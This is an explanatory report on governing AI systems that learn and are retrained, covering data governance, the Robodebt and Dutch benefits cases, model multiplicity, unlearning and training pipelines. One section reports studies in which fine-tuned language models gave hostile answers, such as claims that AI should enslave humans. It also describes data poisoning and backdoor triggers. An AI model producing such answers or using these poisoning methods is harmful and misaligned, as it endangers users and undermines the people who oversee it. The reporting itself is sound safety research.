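# Overseeing AI systems that learn: training, retraining and feedback loops

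## How a learning system differs from rule-based software

A learning system is software that gets its behaviour from fitting a model to data, and that behaviour can change when someone fits the model again. Rule-based software follows instructions written by people, and it does the same thing with the same input until a person edits those instructions. Organisations developed most of their methods for controlling software around rule-based programs such as payroll software and tax calculators. Banks and public agencies now also run learning systems, for instance to stop suspicious payments or to pick benefit claims for inspection. Regulators sometimes write the difference into their definitions. For example, US bank supervisors, in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), exclude deterministic rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial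 theory behind it from the term "model".

### How organisations control rule-based software

A bank might try to block stolen cards with a rule that stops any payment above 2,000 euros to a foreign merchant the customer has never paid before. Someone in the fraud department first writes the rule down as a requirement that colleagues can read and dispute. A programmer turns it into code, and a second programmer reviews the changed lines. Testers then run payments with known right answers through the program, such as one of 2,001 euros that it should stop and one of 1,999 that it should let through. Finally, a manager signs and dates an approval of the change, and the new version goes live.

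Written requirements, code review, testing and change approval all rely on a program's behaviour changing only when someone edits its code. Until then, the requirements still describe the program and past test results still hold. Reviewers need to read only the changed lines because the unchanged ones work as before. Change approval works because every change in behaviour starts with an edit that someone has to submit.

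Even ordinary software can produce different output without a change to its code, such as when someone updates a table of exchange rates or upgrades the operating system. Firms put these updates through the same approvals as code changes. This mostly works, because each update is a separate event and a person can read what changed.

### What training does

Suppose the bank replaces its rules with a trained model. The bank and its model are invented, but the numbers are plausible. The model screens 1,000,000 card payments a month, of which 5,000 are fraudulent.

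Training starts with data: a table of past payments, one row for each, with columns for the amount, the hour, the country, the type of merchant and the recent use of the card. Every row also carries a label, the recorded outcome that the model should predict, here "fraud" or "genuine". The bank's data team then chooses a training objective, the quantity that training pushes the model to improve. For a model that gives each payment a fraud score *p* between 0 and 1, a common choice is log loss:

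L = −(1/n) × Σ [ y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p) ]

Here *n* is the number of payments, and *y* is 1 for a fraud and 0 for a genuine payment. Lower values are better. Before the division by *n*, a fraud with a score of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the total and a fraud with a score of 0.1 adds about 2.30, so confident mistakes increase the total most.

An algorithm goes through the rows many times, making small adjustments to the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to lower L. The team stops when further passes no longer improve the model's results on payments held back from training. The resulting numbers make up the fitted model, which gives any new payment a score. The bank then picks a threshold and blocks every payment that scores above it.

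People chose the columns, supplied the labels, picked the objective and set the threshold, but nobody wrote down what a suspicious payment looks like. If the team runs the same training code on payments up to March and again on payments up to April, it gets two different models, and a reviewer comparing the code will find no changes. Approving the code therefore does not amount to approving the model's behaviour.

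The invented model blocks 10,000 payments a month, and 4,000 of them are fraudulent. The whole month looks like this:

| | Fraudulent | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Let through | 1,000 | 989,000 | 990,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

Two ratios describe how well the model does. Precision is the share of blocked payments that are fraudulent, here 4,000 out of 10,000, or 40%. Recall is the share of all fraud that the model catches, here 4,000 out of 5,000, or 80%. Raising one usually lowers the other. If the bank lowers the threshold, it blocks more payments, catches more fraud and annoys more honest customers, so recall rises while precision tends to fall.

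Plain accuracy, the share of payments the model gets right, would be a poor guide here. The model is right about 993,000 payments in a million, or 99.3%, but a bank that blocked nothing would be right about 995,000.

Labels also arrive late. Customers can take up to 90 days to notice and report the 1,000 missed frauds, and until each one is reported, the bank's records list it as a genuine payment. The bank retrains the model (fits it again on newer data) every month, so each run uses some labels that are still wrong.

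### Three kinds of learning system

Some learning systems are trained once, tested and put into use with their parameters fixed. Controls designed for rule-based software work fairly well for these systems, since a test result from the day of release still describes the same model a year later. A fixed fraud model may still get worse, though, as thieves find new methods and the payments it checks change.

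Other systems, such as the invented fraud model, get new versions at intervals. Between retraining runs, the fraud model behaves like a fixed system. Each run produces a candidate model, which the bank can compare with the current one before deciding whether to switch. The bank makes this decision twelve times a year, each time about a model that no person wrote.

In online learning, the system updates its model automatically while in use. An online version of the fraud model would adjust its parameters slightly whenever a customer reported a theft, perhaps hundreds of times a day. The bank could not test each new version before release, because every update would change the model already in use. But it could limit in advance how far the updates can move the parameters, monitor the results, and keep copies of earlier versions to restore if needed.

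Many generative AI models, which write text or make images on request, do not learn from their conversations while in use, though people often suppose they do. But their developers often replace them, sometimes every few months. A company that uses such a model over the internet does not control when this happens, and may find that the supplier has retired the version it tested.

### Matching controls to systems

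A firm with forty models cannot watch all of them equally closely, and needs some way of deciding which get the heavier controls. Lanzolla, Pagani and Tucci (2026), in *Scaling AI with Adaptive Governance*, sort AI systems by two questions. One is whether the system keeps learning. Static systems work within fixed parameters, as credit-scoring models do. Adaptive systems take in data from their own operation and revise the relations between variables, as some trading platforms do. The other question is reach. A narrow system confines its errors to one task, such as spotting odd entries in a single stream of transactions, while a wide one, such as a system that plans supply chains across borders, affects several functions or countries at once. The two questions give four cells:

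| | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow reach | Rules-based controls | Rules-based controls and ex-post alignment |
| Wide reach | Rules-based controls and propagation-risk controls | All three together |

Rules-based controls check against limits that people can state in advance. At one bank, the team behind a model for raising credit limits documents the training data, how it will detect later changes in the data, what happens to customers just above or below the threshold, and its tests for bias. An independent unit reviews the document before release, and internal audit later verifies that the team took the steps. Another lender ran 100 existing client files through each new lending model and had its relationship managers compare the model's advice with their own.

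Ex-post alignment means judging outcomes after the event, for systems whose inner workings nobody can trace. A system that watches for market manipulation at the stock exchange operator Nasdaq can raise hundreds of alerts a second. Compliance officers and data scientists review the flagged trades and record why they think each alert is genuine or false, and developers use those conclusions to adjust the thresholds. Propagation-risk controls deal with errors that spread from one system to another. Lanzolla and colleagues give the example of the European Central Bank's cyber-resilience stress test, which maps how banks, clearing houses and payment systems depend on one another and simulates how a local breakdown would spread.

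The grid is useful for a first sorting, but it has no clear place for a model that its owner retrains every month. Such a model stays fixed between retrainings but changes over the course of a year. The article lists fraud detection among the narrow tasks that suit rules-based controls, but it also lists "dynamic" fraud detection among the adaptive systems. The hypothetical fraud model is probably better classed as adaptive, because each month's payments are added to its training data. A bank that classed it as static would skip the checks on outcomes.

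Between 2022 and 2025, Lanzolla and colleagues interviewed senior people responsible for AI governance, risk and products at Microsoft, Barclays, Kyriba, Nasdaq, Lloyds, Danske Bank and the Abu Dhabi Finance Department. They then compared the interviews with public documents from more than 40 other financial institutions. This is good evidence of what large firms do, or at least of what their managers describe. The article does not compare firms that match controls to cells with firms that do not, so whether the matching prevents failures remains a matter of judgement.

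### A rule that anyone could read

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services used to try to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised 1.73 billion Australian dollars in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme 'cruel and crude'*. The scheme relied heavily on income averaging, a rule that can be stated in one sentence: divide a person's income for the year evenly over the fortnights, and treat the result as what the person earned in each one.

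Benefit entitlement was calculated fortnightly, so the averaging rule failed for anyone with uneven earnings. A student might earn 26,000 dollars in thirteen fortnights of full-time work, then earn nothing and receive benefit for the other thirteen. Averaging assigns 1,000 dollars to every fortnight of the year, which can create a debt for money the student was fully entitled to. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation by the academic who wrote an expert report on averaging for the later public inquiry, explains that the method assumed stable earnings all year, which was unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, especially students.

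Testing against a specification would not have caught this, because if the specification calls for averages, software that averages correctly passes. Anyone can check a written rule, but somebody still has to ask whether the rule is right. The first outside investigator did not stop it either. In April 2017 the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink's automated debt system* (2017) attributed many of the problems to weak project planning, system testing and risk management. But he also found the system "capable of accurately calculating the debt", as Computerworld's *Ombudsman* (2017) reported. Six years later the head of the public inquiry, in a preface that Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprinted, called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology".

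Once investigators examined the Robodebt software, they could state its rule, show why it produced false debts and give the dates on which it applied. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) records that in 2020 the government decided to reduce to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. That decision depended on officials being able to identify those debts.

The gaps were about what people had done. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) received over 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, but found so little direct evidence of what had happened that it had to rebuild much of the story from emails and briefs. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) then wrote a further report on the conduct of six individuals.

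### A model whose weights kept moving

The Dutch benefits office, Dienst Toeslagen, ran a risk classification model from April 2013 to November 2019. The model was part of a larger scandal in which the office applied the law so strictly that a small error could cost parents their whole childcare benefit. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter of 26 November to parliament, explains how the model worked. Each month it gave every pending award of housing or childcare benefit a score between 0 and 1 for its risk of error. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of awards scored below 0.2. Staff examined as many of the highest-scoring awards as they had time for. They made every decision about entitlement themselves, without knowing the score or why they had been given the case.

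Staff built the model in 2013 from past applications that their colleagues had found correct or incorrect. Later they added new examples, some drawn at random and some picked by the model itself. Using the model's own picks created a feedback loop, in which a model's outputs shape its later training data. The weights of the indicators changed with each refresh. Since staff supplied the examples and chose which indicators to offer, in the terms used above it looks more like a model that its owners retrained at intervals than a "self-learning" system, the heading under which members of parliament discussed it.

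One indicator recorded whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and not having it raised the score. According to the ministry, the indicator's influence shrank each year because the training examples included more and more correct applications from people without Dutch nationality. Staff removed it for childcare benefit in October 2018 and for housing benefit after April 2019. The Dutch data protection authority later ruled the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. For about five years, the strength of this unlawful factor depended on the training examples and could change without anyone deciding to change it.

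When parliament asked how heavily each indicator had counted and when, the ministry could not answer. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021) of 8 December explains that the model weighed the indicators in combination, and that the weights and cut-off values could differ from month to month. If one indicator were removed, the others would shift to compensate. The ministry promised to analyse whether each indicator had had much or little influence on who was selected. In its *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, delivered in April 2022, the ministry concluded that it could not isolate the influence of any single indicator.

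The ministry could recover the pattern of who was inspected. From 2014 to 2019, staff examined about 79,000 people in roughly 92,000 cases that the model had selected. Among the selected childcare cases, 21% of applicants did not have Dutch nationality, compared with 4% of all recipients. For housing benefit, the figures were 31% and 7%. The selected childcare applicants had an average income of 14,948 euros, compared with 38,485 for all recipients. The ministry pointed out that people on low incomes receive the highest benefits and so risk the largest repayments, which explains part of the skew.

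Poor record-keeping, as well as learning, seems to account for the missing information. The ministry's argument about shifting weights holds for a model retrained without the indicator, but it is weaker for a saved version. If the office had kept each month's model with its inputs, analysts could have changed one value, kept the rest the same and seen the new score. The office had kept far too little for that. The analysis covers nothing from 2013, and the indicator scores for 2014 could not be retrieved from the archive. The ministry sent parliament more than seventy documents but would not guarantee the set was complete, because most had never entered a central archive.

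The same weakness made it hard to trace where the scores had gone. In April 2022 the ministry had to correct its earlier account, acknowledging in a letter printed by the Tweede Kamer (2022), the lower house of parliament, that other investigations had also used the scores. The consultancy PwC then reviewed some two thousand documents and spoke to more than 50 employees. It reported in *Onderzoek gebruik risicoscores van het risicoclassificatiemodel* (2023) that it still could not fully establish how widely the scores had circulated, partly because the office had kept no record of one-off requests for them. The ministry had also lost track of which of its models learned. In November 2021 it answered a question by saying that the benefits office was using no self-learning models. Three months later, in another letter to the Tweede Kamer (2022), it conceded that it had wrongly left out a second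 model that used a comparable technique.

It is also unclear whether the model made things worse for the people it selected. Dienst Toeslagen's *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) compared 1,200 files selected by the model with 1,200 from other checks, and found no sign that staff had treated the model's cases more harshly. However, one of its two comparison groups, the one for housing benefit, was unsuitable. The study also did not assess whether the model had been right to select anyone, and referred to the 2022 analysis for the reasons nobody could reconstruct this. In that analysis, the ministry concluded that for any future model it should document and archive information at every stage, from development to use, and consider checking a random sample of cases alongside those the model selects.

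## What data governance controls and what it misses

The Dutch benefits office could not explain its model's selections, partly because it had not kept the data behind them. Deciding what to keep is part of data governance, the arrangements for who makes decisions about an organisation's data and who is accountable for them. Large organisations developed these arrangements long before they trained models, mainly to keep their reports consistent and satisfy auditors, so they were a natural starting point when training began.

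### Five decisions about data

A 2010 framework divides data governance into five decision areas. An organisation gives a person or committee the right to decide in each area, and can hold that right centrally or spread it across business units. Directors might set the principles for a whole bank, while the head of card payments is responsible for the quality of card records. Governance settles who may set the standard for an accurate card record, and day-to-day management chooses and applies the measures.

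For the invented bank with its fraud model, the five areas might look like this:

| Area | What someone has to decide | A decision at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | What the organisation may use its data for | Staff may train fraud models on payment records but may not use them to price loans |
| Quality | How accurate, current, complete and trustworthy data must be for each use | A fraud label counts as final after 90 days |
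| Metadata | How to describe data so that others read it correctly | "Fraud" means that a customer reported a theft and an investigator confirmed it |
| Access | Who may see or change data, and how the bank logs this | Model builders see payments without names or card numbers |
| Lifecycle | How long to keep data, and when to archive or delete it | The bank deletes payment records after seven years |

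Data quality depends on the use. Provisional fraud labels are good enough for a weekly estimate of losses, but they are a poor basis for training.

### Data duties in the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU AI Act makes much of this a legal duty for developers of "high-risk" systems, such as tools that predict whether a prisoner will reoffend. The article covers the data used to train a model, to compare versions during development (validation) and to run the final tests. The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the wording as of 27 July 2026.

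Developers must keep track of where their data came from and, for personal data, the original reason for collecting them. They must attend to labelling and cleaning, state their assumptions about what the data measure, and judge whether they have enough suitable data. They must also look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". This applies to the Dutch model, which supplied some of its own training examples. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, and they must suit the place and setting in which people will use the system. If a high-risk system involves no training, these duties apply only to its test data.

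The law treats labels as part of the data, as the explanatory passage reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67* makes explicit. The passage also gives the purpose of the data governance duty, which is that systems should work safely and as intended and not become a source of unlawful discrimination.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through Regulation 2026/1744, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks up the changes. To check whether a system treats ethnic groups differently, a developer may need to know people's ethnicity, but data protection law tightly restricts the use of such data. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a new Article 4a allows developers to use such data to find and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymised data would not be adequate. They must protect the data, limit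 their reuse and delete them once the bias is corrected. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the same amendments delay the high-risk duties for many systems until 2027 and 2028.

Article 10 would not apply to the invented bank, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but exempts the detection of financial fraud. The article is still a useful checklist.

### What these controls prevent

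Because customers report some frauds late, training on the newest payments would lead the fraud model to give low scores to thefts that nobody has reported yet. The 90-day rule in the table prevents most of this, but the bank then trains on older payments and may be slower to pick up a new kind of theft. A completeness check would detect that one country's records were missing. A rule on permitted uses, properly enforced, could have kept nationality out of the Dutch model before its first training in 2013.

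A study of prisons in Catalonia illustrates how much labels can matter. Staff there have used a scoring tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to judge the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. The label, whether a prisoner reoffended, is hard to get right because someone may return to prison for a crime committed before the first sentence. Staff apply the legal rules by hand and irregularly, so the training data is out of date.

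For *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), Singh and Castillo wrote a program that applies those rules. Researchers at the Catalan justice department corrected random samples of its labels, and Singh and Castillo revised the program until its labels matched the researchers'. This gave them 17,542 labelled releases, 17 times as many as in RisCanvi's training set. Among people released in 2019, RisCanvi missed 84.3% of those who later reoffended. A simple points-based model trained on the new labels missed 17.0%.

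Better data does not explain all of the improvement. The new model also wrongly flagged 43.0% of the people who did not reoffend, against 5.2% for RisCanvi, so it classified people as risks much more readily. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of reoffenders and non-reoffenders that a model classifies correctly, is a fairer comparison. It rose from 55.3% to 70.0%, and some of that gain may come from the different training method.

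### Accurate data for the wrong target

US health systems run programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Places are expensive, so many health systems use a commercial risk score to help choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of them. Unusually for outsiders, the researchers could see its inputs and training objective as well as its scores.

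A study compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for a programme if an algorithm scored them above the 97th percentile. At that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8, even though the algorithm did not use race.

The problem came from the label, because the developer had trained the algorithm to predict how much a patient would cost in the following year as a stand-in for how much care the patient would need. The algorithm predicted cost well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients. The researchers attributed this gap to barriers to getting care and to the way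 the health system treats Black patients. A model that predicts cost correctly will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

To test the effect of the label alone, the team trained three new models in the same way on two thirds of the data, and gave each a different outcome to predict. They then looked at the top 3% of patients that each model picked from the remaining third:

| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among those picked |
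|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models predicted all the outcomes reasonably well, so a team that looked only at predictive performance could have justified choosing any of them. But the proportion of Black patients nearly doubled from the first model to the last.

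A data quality team would have had little reason to object to the cost column. Insurance claims record cost well, and the algorithm's developers knew what the column contained. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3,695,943 patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined cost with health, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients, relative to White patients with the same score, from 48,772 to 7,758, or by 84%.

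Doctors could have compensated for the score, since they saw patients' records and decided on many of the enrolments, but they did so only slightly. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with an estimated 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random.

### One dataset, many models

Training usually involves chance. A neural network, for example, starts from random parameters and processes its data in random order. A number called the seed determines these random choices, so two runs with different seeds produce different models from the same data and code. The models usually score about the same on held-out data, and developers have often treated them as interchangeable.

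D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed why this is risky. They trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. On the usual test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation (a measure of how far copies typically fall from the average) of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the usual test was almost no help in predicting its accuracy on the pixelated images.

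Researchers call it underspecification when many different models fit the data about equally well and chance determines which one the developer gets. One team tested ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from their training data than on the standard test. Ten copies of a model for skin conditions also varied in accuracy within particular skin types, but this evidence is weaker because chance in the test sample could explain the variation in three of the four types the team analysed.

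Bad data cause a more familiar kind of failure. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer model that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Any model that learned from those pictures would tend to make the same mistake, and training on pictures without ink would help. The 50 image classifiers were trained on identical data and still behaved differently.

Later researchers call the same problem model multiplicity. According to *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a systematic review, 35% of the papers on the subject deal with models that perform equally well but give conflicting predictions. In a preprint, *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues tested which source of chance matters most. They trained groups of 100 neural networks on each of five standard datasets. Within each group they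 varied the starting parameters, the order of the data, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), or all three. Average accuracy on a given dataset stayed within about 1.5 points whatever they varied. The starting parameters often caused the most conflicting predictions. Models that gave the same answer could still rely on different features of the input.

How much this affects people depends on the task. Singh and Castillo produced 78 similarly accurate models for the Catalan prisons. Two models picked at random gave the same answer for 91% of people, and all 78 gave the same answer for nearly 70%. Most of the other people had scores close to the cut-off between high and low risk. The models may have differed so little because each had to meet extra conditions, such as lowering a prisoner's score for progress in rehabilitation. When the models disagree about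 someone, Singh and Castillo propose using the lowest score any of them gives, in line with the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused.

They also worked out how large such disagreement can get. In the simplest case, two models that are each wrong about a share L of cases, up to a half, can disagree on at most 2L of the cases. The maximum occurs when the models never make the same mistake. The invented fraud model is wrong about 7,000 payments in a million, so a second model with the same precision and recall could disagree with it on 14,000 payments. Each model would block 10,000 payments, but they would have only 3,000 of those in common. Real models usually share many mistakes, so the overlap would be much larger. But the bank would have to compare the two models payment by payment to find out how much they overlap, because their summary figures would be identical.

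### Records that look harmless

Companies often adapt large language models, the systems behind chatbots, by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and received insecure code with no warning. When they then asked the model a selected set of questions on other subjects, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, whereas the original model almost never did.

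A security scanner would have found the flaws in the code, but the flaws alone do not account for the result. In a second set of examples, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Models fine-tuned on those examples did not show the effect.

Other teams have reproduced the result and found some limits. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, reckless financial advice or dangerous tips for extreme sports, and got harmful answers up to 40% of the time. They saw the effect in quite small models too. Any competent doctor would reject the medical examples, so ordinary quality review would prevent some of these cases. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore normal behaviour,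 so a firm that spots the problem can correct it with fairly little extra data.

Reading the examples does not help against subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) described in *Subliminal Learning*. They told one copy of a model to act as though it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. After removing anything that was not a plain list of numbers, they fine-tuned a second copy on the lists. Asked for its favourite animal, the second copy answered "owl" more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning. In another experiment, lists from a misaligned model (one that gives harmful answers) passed on some of that behaviour, even after the team removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

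Subliminal learning seems to need special conditions. The effect mostly vanished when the two models came from different starting models. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) found that rewording the prompts was usually enough to suppress it. Still, firms commonly train new models on the output of their existing ones, and the old and new models may well share a starting point.

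There is no reason to expect a fraud model that only scores payments to express hostile opinions. The bank would face this risk if, for instance, it fine-tuned a customer-service chatbot on old conversations or on text from another chatbot.

### Deleting a record after training

Suppose a customer asks the bank to delete her payments and the bank agrees. Staff can quickly remove the rows from the table, but the parameters of the current fraud model still reflect them. If the bank trains from scratch every month, the next release will no longer reflect her payments. If each run continues from last month's parameters, some trace of them may remain indefinitely. One customer's payments will rarely make a visible difference to a model that has learned from millions. The problem is more serious when thousands of people withdraw their data, or when a model can reproduce text from its training data.

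Machine unlearning means trying to remove the influence of particular records without retraining the whole model. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that splits the training data into portions, trains one model on each and combines their predictions. When someone withdraws a record, the developer retrains only the model trained on the portion containing it. This was 4.63 times as fast as retraining everything on a dataset of purchases, and 2.45 times as fast on photographs of house numbers. The method gives a strong guarantee that the record's influence is removed, but a developer has to adopt it before training starts, and models that see only part of the data may be less accurate.

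For large language models, researchers mostly try to adjust the parameters after training instead. It is hard to tell whether this has worked. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that models treated with methods designed to preserve their general abilities retained, on average, 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have forgotten. When the parameters were stored with fewer digits, a routine step that makes a model cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83%.

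The US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, has taken the simpler approach of ordering companies to delete whole models. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, which it alleged had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos, along with the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. A 2022 settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, concerned a diet app that had gathered children's data without their parents' permission. The company paid $1.5 million and had to destroy the algorithms it had derived from the data. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to similar deletions after using face recognition in its shops to look for shoplifters.

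Deleting the model removes any doubt about what it still contains, but it also destroys what the model learned from data the company held lawfully. To comply with a deletion requirement, a company must know which models used which data, so it needs version records for both.

### Is AI governance just data governance done properly?

Some practitioners think data governance is enough to oversee AI systems that learn, and regard separate AI committees as duplication. Their best evidence comes from Obermeyer and colleagues, who studied a health care algorithm and concluded that developers could fix its bias by changing the labels in the data, without any new statistical technique. Article 10 of the EU AI Act also requires developers to state what they assume the data measure. A developer required to write "we assume that cost measures the need for care" would have given doctors a specific claim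 to challenge.

So a definition that includes the choice of label would do much to prevent the health-cost failure. It might not have been enough, because predicting cost was normal practice. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the harm by comparing the scores with diagnoses and laboratory results for Black and White patients. Whoever governs the data would also need to run that comparison and have enough authority to question the programme's purpose.

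Defining data governance to cover only the data would not eliminate underspecification. The data office could still help by collecting test cases for the conditions in which the model will be used, such as photographs from a new camera. Adding those photographs to the training data might narrow the differences between copies of the model for that camera, but the same problem could recur with the next camera. Someone has to test each retrained model and reject any that fail.

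Better metadata would prevent some failures in fine-tuned language models. A firm that recorded which model had written each training example could refuse examples from any model that shared a starting point with its own, unless it trusted that model. This would block the main known route for subliminal learning. A ban on insecure code in the training data would likewise have avoided the result that Betley and colleagues reported. But they learned only by questioning the finished model that training on such code could make it give hostile answers on unrelated subjects. Similar testing may reveal other harmful combinations of examples.

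Data governance covers deletion only if the firm counts a trained model as data. A lifecycle policy could list every model's data sources and require staff to retrain or delete the model when a source must be deleted. The Federal Trade Commission has in effect imposed such a rule case by case. A data office that adopted this policy would need people who can train and test models, and the power to take a model out of service.

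## Controlling the training pipeline

A training pipeline is the sequence of steps that turns raw data into a model ready for release. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and other Google engineers pointed out that the code that fits the model is usually a small part of the pipeline. They also warned that changing one input to a trained model can change the weight it gives to all the others. The Dutch ministry had this problem when it tried to isolate the effect of nationality. Some of the same engineers later published the ML Test Score (2017), a list of 28 checks on data, models, infrastructure and monitoring. A team earns half a point for each check it does by hand and documents, and a full point for each one it has automated. The overall score is the lowest of the four subtotals, so thorough tests of the model cannot make up for unchecked data.

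### One run and its record

The invented bank starts each monthly run by copying a fixed set of payments, the data snapshot, to a place where nobody can edit it. Staff attach the labels and calculate the features, the columns the model will use, such as the number of payments a card has made in the past day. They set the training objective, fit the model and evaluate it on payments not used to fit it. Finally, they enter the model in the model register, which lists every version the bank has trained, with its status and approvals.

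A training record goes into the register with each model. For the run of October 2026 it might look like this:

| Step | Entry | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| Data snapshot | Payments from 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026, copied on 1 October 2026; 12,000,000 rows; file fingerprint | Data office |
| Labels | Fraud definition, version 3; 60,000 frauds; every payment at least 90 days old | Head of fraud investigations, after telling the model's owner |
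| Features | 41 columns; feature code, version 118; a 42nd column tried and dropped | Data engineers, with a second reviewer |
| Objective | Log loss; weight on frauds 1 | Model's owner, with approval from an independent validator |
| Fitting | Small neural network trained from scratch on July 2025 to April 2026; learning rate 0.001; seeds 1 to 5; software versions attached | Model builders |
| Evaluation | May 2026 for comparisons and for setting the threshold; June 2026 for one final test, with 10,000 payments blocked and 3,980 of 5,000 frauds caught | Test team; builders cannot open the June payments |
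| Register | Candidate 2026-10, seed 1, awaiting a release decision | Register keeper, who can add entries but not edit old ones |

The snapshot ends in June because the bank treats fraud labels as final after 90 days. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the whole file that changes if anyone alters a single payment. After the June test, the builders may want to refit the model on all twelve months so that it learns from the latest thefts. That would produce a new, untested model, so the bank needs to decide in advance whether to allow it.

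The Dutch benefits office lost track of which of its models learned from data. With a register of how each version was trained, the ministry could have looked this up.

### Problems before fitting starts

Suppose the bank's investigators start counting "friendly fraud", in which customers dispute purchases they made themselves, as fraud. The label column keeps its name and format, so a completeness check would miss the change, but the model learns to treat some ordinary shopping as theft. A jump from 5,000 to 6,000 frauds a month might alert someone, while a smaller change would pass for normal variation. If each definition has a version number, the team can spot the change and relabel the older payments, or train only on payments labelled under one definition.

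Features can also differ between training and use. When a customer pays, some foreign shops have not yet sent in that day's transactions, so the live count of recent payments on the card is too low. In the snapshot, taken months later, the count is complete. The model is therefore trained and tested on better information than it will have in use, and it performs better in tests than it will in use. The ML Test Score includes a check that the training pipeline and the live system calculate the same values. The bank can avoid most of the problem by saving the feature values that the live system calculates and training on those, but it then has to wait months before it can train on a new feature.

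Outsiders may tamper with the data too. Few people can alter a bank's payment records, but anyone can add to them by spending money. A gang could make hundreds of small purchases at a shop it controls and dispute none of them, so that the model learns to trust the shop. Language model developers collect much of their text from the internet, and in 2025 researchers reported that a few hundred planted documents could be enough to make a model respond to a hidden trigger. The fingerprint doesn't protect against this, because it only reveals changes made after the snapshot. The bank has to look for suspicious patterns before taking the snapshot, such as a new shop with a sudden run of undisputed payments.

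### Leakage

Leakage occurs when training uses information that would be unavailable in real use, which makes a model look better in tests than it will be in practice. Kapoor and Narayanan drew attention to the problem in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022). Their catalogue covers 294 papers in 17 fields, according to Roy's *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026).

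In fraud detection, teams often cause leakage by doing two steps in the wrong order. Frauds are rare, so many teams add artificial ones to the data. A common method, called SMOTE, takes one fraud, finds another similar to it and creates a new row at a random point between them:

new row = fraud A + δ × (fraud B − fraud A), where δ is a random number between 0 and 1

A team that creates artificial fraud records before dividing the data into training and test sets will get some training rows made from frauds in the test set. Roy measured the effect on records of 7,043 telephone customers, where the task was to predict who would leave. He trained ten kinds of model with 15 seeds each. Creating the artificial rows before the split raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 13.1 points on average. About 36% of those rows came from customers in the test set. Teams can instead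 give the rare cases more weight in the training objective. When Roy applied the weighting before the split, the scores did not rise, because weighting creates no new rows.

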